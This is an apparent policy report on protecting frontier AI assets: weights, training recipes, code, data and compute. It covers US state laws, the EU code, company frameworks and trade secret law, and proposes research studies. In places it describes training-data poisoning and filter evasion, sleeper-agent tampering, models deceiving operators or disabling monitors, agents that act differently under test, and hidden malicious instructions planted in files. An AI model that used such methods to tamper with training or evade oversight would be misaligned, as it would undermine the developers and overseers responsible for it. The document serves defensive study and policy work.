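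Sharing information only with a government also prevents the public from judging how the government uses it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the administration won't publish its framework for testing frontier models. The article notes that nobody tests cars or approves medicines in secret, but defends the decision partly on the grounds that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable.

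### What would change each side's mind

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers could investigate.

| Question | What would favour secrecy | What would favour openness |
|---|---|---|
| How soon do rivals find a method on their own? | Capable teams using only public papers take years | They usually succeed within months |
| Does a leader use extra time for safety? | Companies with a long lead delay models to fix problems | They use the lead to build the next model sooner |
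| Do outsiders need to know the design? | Evaluators find the same faults without it | They find serious faults only after seeing it |
| Who uses published post-training methods? | Criminals gain abilities they couldn't otherwise get | Most of the benefit goes to defenders and ordinary researchers |

The answers could differ from one insight to another, so a company might reasonably publish a way of detecting deception while hiding a cheaper training recipe. But they would not settle every disagreement, because Aschenbrenner mainly fears that a hostile state will catch up, while Konwinski mainly fears that a few companies will control who can take part. Even if they agreed that secrecy would keep a method from China for a year, they could still disagree about whether that delay justified the secrecy.

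## What laws, standards and company commitments cover

Lawmakers have so far left companies to decide which methods to keep secret. Three US states have laws on frontier AI, and their explicit security rules cover only unreleased weights. The European Union's code of practice also covers training data and data centres. US trade secret law covers code, data and methods, but it mostly applies after someone has taken them.

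| Instrument | Force | What it protects | Against which loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Law, for large developers | Unreleased weights | Confidentiality and integrity |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of meeting a legal duty | Unreleased weights and the data centres that hold them; training data | Mainly confidentiality for weights and data centres; integrity for data |
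| Anthropic's policy | Company plans and recommendations | Weights; training data and code | Confidentiality and integrity for weights; integrity for data and code |
| OpenAI's policies | Company policy | Models in development; research systems | Unauthorised access, including by its own models |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company policy | Weights | Confidentiality |
| US trade secret law | Law | Secret code, data, methods and hardware designs | Confidentiality |
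| NIST's 2024 guidance | Voluntary | Code, training data and weights | Confidentiality and integrity |

These rules mainly cover model weights because most of them address what a dangerous model could do. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons, and tighten security if it does. A training recipe can't be tested this way, although a rival could use it to build a dangerous model later.

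Timing probably matters too. California and the EU settled their rules in 2025, when RAND had published security levels only for model weights. The EU code names that RAND study. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the same month RAND published levels for algorithmic insights, but the law used the same core template as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

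### The three state laws

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the word presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

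The law requires a developer to describe its own security practices in a framework and then follow them, but it sets no minimum level of security. If the developer chose to include its training code in the framework, it would probably have to protect the code as described or face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, though $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

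California's law requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, only if it results in death or bodily injury. It does not require them to report stolen code, data or methods. Based on what is public, the law would not have required a report of the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum, the TanStack attack or the Mercor breach.

Two other clauses could apply indirectly to code and compute. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The company might therefore have to report a model that secretly disabled a monitoring program, but might not have to report an employee who did the same.

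New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical to California's, although the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can also add reporting requirements, perhaps covering stolen code or training methods, but these wouldn't require companies to prevent theft.

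Illinois's law has the same clause on unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, so they will have no obvious reason to criticise a badly protected training recipe.

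An audit could expose secrets by letting more people see them. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets companies require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies.

California, New York and the earlier Illinois text also let companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Companies must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. They can therefore avoid publishing their algorithmic insights, but these laws do not require them to protect those insights from theft.

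### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the Act's introductory text, suggests doing this by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The list covers nearly everything except source code, but recitals help people interpret a law and don't create duties of their own.

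The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns the Act's general duty into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

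Each signatory chooses a security goal, stating which kinds of attacker it intends to stop. Under the code's detailed measures for weights, the signatory keeps a register of every copy, encrypts stored weights, limits who can reach them and restricts entry to data centres. The code has one short measure for training data, "checking training data for indications of tampering", listed under insider threats. It doesn't specify how thorough the check must be, and a quick check would easily miss 250 poisoned documents in a large dataset.

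Code and algorithmic insights are protected mostly incidentally. Multi-factor logins, software updates and email filters make the whole network safer, including the repositories and research notes on it. But a company could take every measure listed for model weights and still let all its staff read its best training recipe.

The security commitment also exempts a company if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, even if the training method would be valuable to a rival. The commitment ends once the company publishes a model's weights, although the data and code behind them may still be secret.

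The EU's code of practice also creates new copies of some algorithmic insights by requiring signatories to report them. Before selling a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the model's architecture, training method and data at a high level. The report must cover developments that materially change the risks, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, or new architectures that make them much more efficient. Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

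The AI Office needs some of this information to judge what is coming, and a summary is much less useful to a thief than working source code. Even so, a rival that learns a method works may decide to try it. The AI Office holds such summaries from several competing companies, which makes it an attractive target. According to the code of practice, EU confidentiality rules protect the reports, but the AI Office's own security matters just as much.

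The number of companies involved could grow. The experts who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

### What the companies promise

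Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures by itself, because stopping to add protections while rivals carried on might make the world less safe. This version took effect on 8 July, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks company policies, has since recorded one dated 14 August.

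The July policy covers sabotage of training in more detail than the state laws do. Anthropic plans to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" once AI can automate much of AI research, and to use AI to search them for suspicious insiders and for "training processes or data" that conflict with the published principles for its models. This could help catch someone giving a model a hidden loyalty. Anthropic also recommends that the industry use "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review" to limit sabotage by AI models. Compartmentalization would also make methods harder to steal, though that isn't the stated reason for it.

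One test for reaching that stage is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9²). METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, which would mean about 65-fold growth on the same scale. That is close to the threshold, though benchmark scores and effective compute measure different things.

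OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also bases safeguards on what models can do. Models that reach or approach a critical level of dangerous capability "require additional safeguards" during development, whether or not OpenAI releases them, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The essay objects that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would trigger these safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security risk management for regulators.

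OpenAI's more recent changes protect its research systems as well as its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was tightening network access and permissions after the Hugging Face incident, and was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reviewed research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and required changes to some. These measures were meant to contain its own models, but tighter permissions would also hinder an intruder looking for code.

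The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. The framework's security measures are meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies list their training data and proprietary algorithms alongside their internal models, then decide whether each needs more protection. This would be a modest first step, since a company can't protect them well without knowing where all the copies are.

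### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it meets two main conditions. It must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the assets that AI companies can protect this way. A company's secret selection of public web pages might qualify, although the pages themselves can't. A chip's design can also be a trade secret, but the chip itself can't because it isn't information.

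The results of failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that expensive research proving a process won't work could be of great value to a competitor. A list of 15 failed training methods might therefore qualify, even though a strict definition of algorithmic insights would exclude it.

Owners don't have to register trade secrets, so employees and courts learn what an owner considers secret from its security measures. According to The Hacker News, Linwei Ding's lawyer argued that Google's documents couldn't contain trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them, and said that "Google chose openness over security". The jury still convicted Ding, so wide access inside a company doesn't automatically destroy a trade secret, but other companies can't infer from one verdict how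 much protection is enough. A company at ISL3, with named compartments and signed agreements, would have better evidence that it protected its secrets than one that relied on its managers' habits.

### Why the remedy usually comes too late

An owner can ask a court to stop someone from using a secret, order the return of files and award damages. If the theft was deliberate, the court can add up to twice the damages as a penalty. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order files seized without warning the person who has them. A judge can also block a threatened leak if the owner has evidence that one is likely.

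The owner of a stolen secret has to notice the loss before it can sue, and Google found Ding's earliest uploads 19 months after he began uploading. A court can order a rival to delete a repository, but the rival's researchers may still remember what they read. Courts also have little power over a foreign laboratory with no staff or assets in the country. If the secret becomes public, damages may compensate the owner but can't restore its secrecy.

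Trade secret law also allows people to discover a secret independently or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Much of what outsiders learn by questioning a released model may therefore be legally obtained. The fake accounts in the distillation cases matter because misrepresentation is an improper way to get a secret. A developer would still have to show that the model's answers contained trade secrets, which is doubtful when it sells those answers to millions of customers.

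### What departing staff can take

Employees can use their general skills and experience in a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. For example, a researcher who changes jobs can use her skill at diagnosing unstable training runs, but she can't pass on the exact data mixture from her last project. Memorising a secret instead of copying it doesn't usually make it lawful to use.

Knowledge of failed methods is harder to police. Suppose the researcher knows that a promising idea failed at her old company. She can keep quiet when her new colleagues propose it, but if she chooses her own projects, she is unlikely to spend three months on an idea she expects to fail. Her new employer then benefits from the secret without anyone mentioning it, and a court would struggle to tell this apart from good judgement.

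Federal law doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Employers there would find it difficult to impose long waiting periods like those in Google DeepMind's British contracts.

Companies have therefore sued under trade secret law. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models after selling about $7 million in shares. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire xAI staff for their knowledge of xAI's source code and of how it built data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI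 itself acquired or used the secrets, but she allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

That ruling shows how hard it is to hold a rival responsible as the new employer. Evidence that an engineer took files doesn't prove that the new employer asked for or used them, and the evidence of use would be in that company's private code.

Counihan and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. When people leave, the company should recover their devices, check its logs and require a sworn statement. These measures should catch more people who copy files but won't catch those who rely on memory. The monitoring could also make innocent employees feel watched, since people sell shares for many reasons.

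The same advice includes getting assurances from new employees that they have brought no confidential material. These assurances protect the hiring company in court and could also keep stolen code out of its repositories.

### Published standards and drafts

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in July 2024, adds AI-specific advice to the agency's general guidance on writing secure software. NIST recommends that developers give access to code only to people who need it, protect training data and weights from unauthorised access or changes, and check data for signs of poisoning before using it. The guidance covers more of the four components than the state laws do, but companies don't have to follow it. Because it is about software, it also does little to stop researchers from revealing methods in conversation.

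In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five sets of security controls for AI, including one for developers. In December, it released a preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile for AI.

Voluntary guidance could still gain some legal force through SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company that named NIST's guidance on code and training data in its framework might have to follow it. But the law lets each company choose its standards, so a company could pick one that covers only weights.

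The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is working on defences against the most capable states. Its scheme labels a developer's assets by sensitivity, which addresses a weakness in rules that name only weights. A company could then give a short file of tuned training settings stronger protection than thousands of lines of ordinary website code. It would have to update the labels as research progressed, because the results can turn a routine experiment into its most valuable secret. Adoption of the highest level is a long way off, since even the leading companies are still around level 3 for their weights.

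## What a research programme on these components would need to study

Good standards for these components depend on evidence about which protections work, and there is little of it. RAND published a full framework for keeping weights secret in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published one for algorithmic insights in July 2026. Both match protections to classes of attacker. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable for source code, training data or compute, or for protecting the integrity of any component.

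### What exists for each component

| Component | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Five levels, matched to attackers | Hashes and signatures, but no levels |
| Algorithmic insights | Five levels, matched to attackers | Almost nothing |
| Source code | General guidance on secure software | SLSA's levels, which grade build systems but aren't matched to attackers |
| Training data | Sherman's map of existing security practice | Government guidance, but no levels |
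| Compute | Early work on data centre standards | Checks for faulty chips, and attestation |

Sherman comes closest to a framework for data, mapping each data component to existing security practice by whether the data is stored, in transit or in use, by who might attack it, and by who supplies it. But Sherman leaves out AI agents for simplicity, and the companion study on compute was still to come.

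For source code, Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* applies SLSA and provenance records to models and datasets as well as ordinary programs. These records help a company trace a file's origin, but they don't show how well a training repository would withstand a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank proposal, no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. Work on one has begun, and a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a framework for such a standard and on protecting data centres against the most capable states.

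The gap is widest for integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss it only where it affects secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add integrity to RAND-style security levels, starting with protection against criminal gangs and insiders, but they leave out attacks that slow AI development by putting bugs in the training software.

### Published research agendas

Banerjee and Aarne want US research agencies to hire three programme managers, one each for detecting tampered models, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted AI. *AI Forge* (2026), an agenda by the US defence research agency DARPA and two other government bodies, invites universities to work on problems including provenance and limits for AI agents.

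*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. It would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, and support that spans all four. The web version, published by the think tank IFP, notes that leading companies' codebases can run to billions of lines, which makes them hard to secure.

*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* (Chaver) lists neglected problems that need cybersecurity specialists, including verifying how people use compute and working safely with untrusted AI. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* about its draft standard include whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. The programme for *Securing AI Systems*, a National Academies meeting in April 2026 to set research priorities, had sessions on measuring AI security and securing agents.

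These agendas cover some problems much better than others.

| Line of research | Existing proposals | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and valuing assets | Sherman: map data components to security practice | How many copies an inventory misses, and what each asset is worth |
| Testing what attackers can do | Banerjee and Aarne: government-led mock attacks | Success rates for each class of attacker |
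| Detecting tampering | Banerjee and Aarne: data and model audits; DARPA: provenance | Sabotaged training code |
| Measuring the cost of controls | Banerjee and Aarne: make controls less disruptive | How much any control slows research |
| Limiting AI agents | DARPA: secure sandboxes; Chaver: rules for untrusted AI | How much access a research agent needs |
| Proving security to outsiders | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*: verification methods | Whether outsiders reach the right verdict |

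The agendas describe problems more often than experiments. Apart from the mock attacks, which Banerjee and Aarne propose, the study designs below are suggestions based on the gaps in the last column.

### Finding and valuing every copy

A company could test whether an inventory includes every copy of its secrets by choosing 20 important assets and asking two teams to search for copies separately.

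Suppose one team finds 60 copies, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. Here it suggests a total of 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75 copies. The teams found 70 between them, so about five remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same places, such as private notebooks.

The company also needs to know which assets matter most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate the damage from losing a particular insight. Researchers could estimate it for some insights by retraining a small model without the insight and measuring how much more compute the model needs. They couldn't add up the results, since Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements save much less compute together than their separate savings imply.

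The inventory would succeed if it found nearly all the known copies and if staff's estimates of value roughly matched the measured savings. The main obstacle is that a complete inventory would be extremely useful to a thief, so the company would have to guard it as closely as the most valuable asset it lists.

### Testing attackers instead of asking experts

RAND's ratings of what each class of attacker can do rely on expert judgement. Researchers could replace some of that judgement with mock attacks on code, data and compute.

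Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver, an exercise the US Department of Defense ran in 1997. A team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools, and exposed serious weaknesses. For AI companies, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that intelligence specialists try to break into the infrastructure, while machine-learning security firms are given access and try to corrupt a model. The firms would attack separate test clusters, because damage to a real training run could cost millions of dollars. They would have full access and knowledge of the defences in the first round, and less of both in each later round.

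A study could also give each team the budget of one attacker class and a specific target:

- copy a marked configuration file from the training repository
- get 250 harmless marked documents into a training dataset
- run an unauthorised job on the cluster for a week

Researchers would measure success by how closely the results matched predictions that experts had recorded beforehand. They would need several attempts for each target. If ten attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

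Cost is the main obstacle to testing. Ten attempts at full budget would cost $10,000 for OC1 and $10 million for OC3, but $100 million for OC4 and $10 billion for OC5. Researchers could simulate only part of an attack by the strongest attackers, for example by giving a small team an administrator's stolen account and seeing how far it got. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to test poisoning of pre-training data, because the poison has to survive every later stage of training.

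### Detecting tampering before and after training

Miyazono argues in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that every stage of AI development is vulnerable. An inspector therefore needs ways to check the data and code before training begins, the training run, and the finished model.

Poisoned data is hard to filter out. To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker would need to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be less than 0.0003 per cent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, the model generalises from the data to a trigger and a harmful behaviour that do not appear in it.

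Checking a training run is difficult because the weights change at every step, so the inspector has no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving all the weights of a 2-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes of storage. A company could instead divide the run into 100 segments, save the weights between them and repeat ten of them, chosen at random. If someone had interfered with five segments, this would have a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one. It would add about 10 per cent to the compute bill, and would work only if the company could reproduce its training exactly. Like a rebuild of ordinary software, it would also miss a flaw in the approved code.

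Tampered code needs its own test. One team could train 40 small models and secretly tamper with 20 of them, half through the data and half through the code. Inspectors would judge whether each model had been tampered with, first from the data and code alone, then again after seeing the finished model. A good method should identify most of the tampered models while wrongly flagging at most one of the 20 clean ones. It would be hard to know whether the result holds for a frontier model, which has far more code and data in which to hide something.

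### A trial of compartments

Nobody has published a measurement of how much compartmentalising information slows AI research. A trial could measure this without using any real company secrets.

Sixteen teams of four experienced machine-learning engineers would each do two similar tasks. For each task, a team would have ten working days and a fixed amount of compute to train a small language model to a target score. Before the trial, the organisers would develop four unpublished aids for each task: a data mixture, a change to the architecture, a set of training settings and a list of failed experiments. Each team member would receive one aid, and the team would need to use all four to reach the target quickly.

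Each team would do one task under open rules, with everything in a shared folder, and the other under rules like those at ISL3. Under these rules, members could run each other's improvements as sealed programs but couldn't read them. To learn more, they would ask the organisers for a summary, which would arrive within half a working day. AI agents would have the same access as the person using them. The organisers would randomly decide which rules each team used first and which task it did under each set of rules.

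The main outcome would be the number of working hours to reach the target. For teams that never reached it, the organisers would compare final scores. They would also record:

- compute used
- experiments that colleagues had already tried
- time spent waiting for answers
- attempts to get around the rules
- how many of the four aids each member could explain afterwards

The last of these shows how much a spy could learn by bribing one person. In a further test, an interviewer could try to get the secrets out of participants who had agreed in advance that this might happen.

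**Sample size.** Having each team work under both sets of rules greatly reduces the number of teams needed, because it compares each team with itself. The required number is roughly

n = 7.85 × s² ÷ d²,

where d is the natural logarithm of the slowdown to be detected and s is how much the logarithm of that slowdown varies between teams. The 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose teams' times have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and the correlation between a team's two times is 0.7. Then s² is 2 × 0.3² × (1 − 0.7), or 0.054. For a 20 per cent slowdown, d is 0.182 and n is 13.

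| Slowdown to detect | Teams if each uses both rules | Teams if each uses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 312 |
| 20% | 13 | 86 |
| 30% | 7 | 42 |

The formula slightly understates the number of teams needed in small trials, so the design has 16. Together they would provide 1,280 working days, or nearly six years of one person's time. Testing Aschenbrenner's guess of a 10 per cent slowdown would take about three times as many teams, and a pilot might show that teams vary more than the example assumes.

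Several confounders could distort the trial's results. Teams will probably do better on their second task because they have had practice, so the order has to be random. Teams new to compartments may also waste time learning the rules, so they should practise first. Volunteers may tolerate restrictions better than most researchers. If summaries took three days instead of half a day, the trial would mostly measure the effects of an understaffed security office. The organisers could vary the delay to test how much it affects the results.

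A two-week task would also miss some long-term effects. Researchers might find faster ways to work within the rules, or they might gradually lose the chance conversations that lead to new ideas, and some might resign.

A pilot using teams of only AI agents would be cheap. The organisers could run 312 teams and delete the agents' memories between tasks, which would remove any practice effect. But agents don't talk over lunch or get frustrated, so the results would apply mainly to research that agents do themselves.

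A company could follow the trial with a study of its own staff. If it planned to introduce compartments anyway, it could introduce them to teams in a random order and compare teams that had them with teams still waiting. This would measure the effect on real research, but teams work on different problems, and a few unusual projects could distort the result.

### Limiting agents that need access to everything

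Agents work best with wide access, so the research problem is how much of it a company can remove before they stop being useful.

DARPA asks for sandboxes that limit an agent's actions, permissions and flow of information, so that an agent working across several classification levels can't carry secrets between them. It recognises that checking every action could be too slow. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and each check takes a second, checking them all adds 33 minutes. Checking only the riskiest 2 per cent in advance would add 40 seconds, and the company could review a sample of the rest later.

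A company could compare ways of restricting AI agents' access to its files by giving the agents several hundred research problems that its staff had already solved. Some agents would be able to read everything, some would get only the files named in the task, and some could request more access as they worked. The company would place fake secrets in compartments unrelated to the task and hide malicious instructions in a few files. Under the best arrangement, agents would solve nearly as many problems as they would with full access, while exposing far fewer fake secrets and obeying fewer of the malicious instructions.

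The main obstacle is that people cannot always predict which file will explain a fault. DARPA also warns that capable agents can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Using real problems and ordinary file names would make the test harder to recognise.

### Proving security without revealing secrets

Outsiders need a way to check a company's security claims without learning its methods. A company could create a fake training recipe, protect it exactly as it protects its real ones, and invite evaluators to steal it. If they succeeded, they would reveal a weakness without learning anything valuable.

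Evaluators could also check access records. The company would first publish a hash of its complete log, so that it couldn't change the log without detection. The evaluators would then choose entries at random and ask the company to prove that each access was authorised. If 1 per cent of accesses were unauthorised, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Researchers could measure success by comparing the evaluators' verdict with that of an auditor who had seen everything, and by checking how much the evaluators had learned about the real secrets. A company could still undermine the test by guarding the fake recipe more carefully than its real secrets, or by leaving entries out of the log before publishing the hash. Attestation could help show which logging program was running, but only while its signing keys remained secret.

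The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether a company's certification of its own secure buildings gives as much assurance as government accreditation. Researchers could have company and government inspectors examine the same building, then compare the faults each group finds.

### How one component exposes another

Protecting one component well may achieve little if an attacker can reach it through another.

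| Way in | What it can expose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Compute | Repositories may contain passwords for the cluster |
| Source code | Training data | Filtering rules show an attacker what poison would pass |
| Training data | Algorithmic insights | Labelling instructions may reveal training methods |
| Compute | Code, data and weights | Machines have to load them to use them |
| Weights | Algorithmic insights | Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them |

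The insight levels from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on protection for weights but have no equivalent requirement for training data.

Suppose a thief could get a training recipe by four independent routes, one with a 30 per cent chance of success and three with a 5 per cent chance each. The overall chance of theft is 40 per cent. Blocking one of the 5 per cent routes reduces it to 37 per cent, while halving the chance on the 30 per cent route reduces it to 27 per cent. A company that keeps improving its best defence may therefore reduce its overall risk very little.

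This suggests starting with the inventory and with systems that every component shares, such as logins, build jobs and access logs. Mock attacks could then show which routes are weakest. The compartment trial and the agent tests belong together, because agents with wide access can undermine compartments. Research on detecting tampering will take longer, so it should start alongside the inventory. Proof for outsiders can come last, but companies need to start keeping suitable logs now, since they can't recreate missing records.

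Secure buildings and staff vetting may take years to arrange, so a company can't wait for all the results before planning them. It could delay the most expensive commitments until it has evidence from the trials.

### Who could do the work, and what to publish

Universities could run the compartment trial and many of the tampering tests with small models. DARPA offers university researchers frontier-scale compute and models. Eight leading AI companies helped choose its research problems at a workshop in January 2026. Researchers would need more access to study a company's own systems. Banerjee and Aarne propose that company researchers spend 6 to 12 months on government projects while keeping their jobs. They also suggest part-time programme managers, since many of the best specialists won't leave their main work.

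Every outsider with access adds some risk. By Nevo's formula, with 98 per cent confidence that each person will keep a secret, adding ten researchers to the 50 employees who know it cuts the chance that nobody leaks it from 36 to 30 per cent. Fake secrets and separate test systems avoid most of this risk, so researchers should use real secrets and systems only when nothing else will answer the question.

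Banerjee and Aarne would begin their mock attacks with one or two volunteer companies, add two or three in the second year, and perhaps make participation compulsory for some government contractors by the third. They want the government to classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the companies. Classifying the details of unfixed weaknesses is reasonable, but classifying everything would go too far, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the exercises were realistic or whether companies had improved.

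A better rule would be to publish the study's design beforehand and its overall success rates afterwards, including failures. Researchers should withhold the locations of real secrets, working filter rules, alarm thresholds and instructions for exploiting unfixed flaws. They could publish some of the technical details after a fixed period, once companies have had time to make repairs. An independent reviewer should settle disputes over what to withhold.

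Companies may need legal protection to share the more sensitive findings with each other. Banerjee and Aarne note that existing exemptions from antitrust law don't necessarily cover information about attacks such as data poisoning. They want the government to create an explicit exemption and a centre through which developers, data centre operators and security agencies can exchange warnings.
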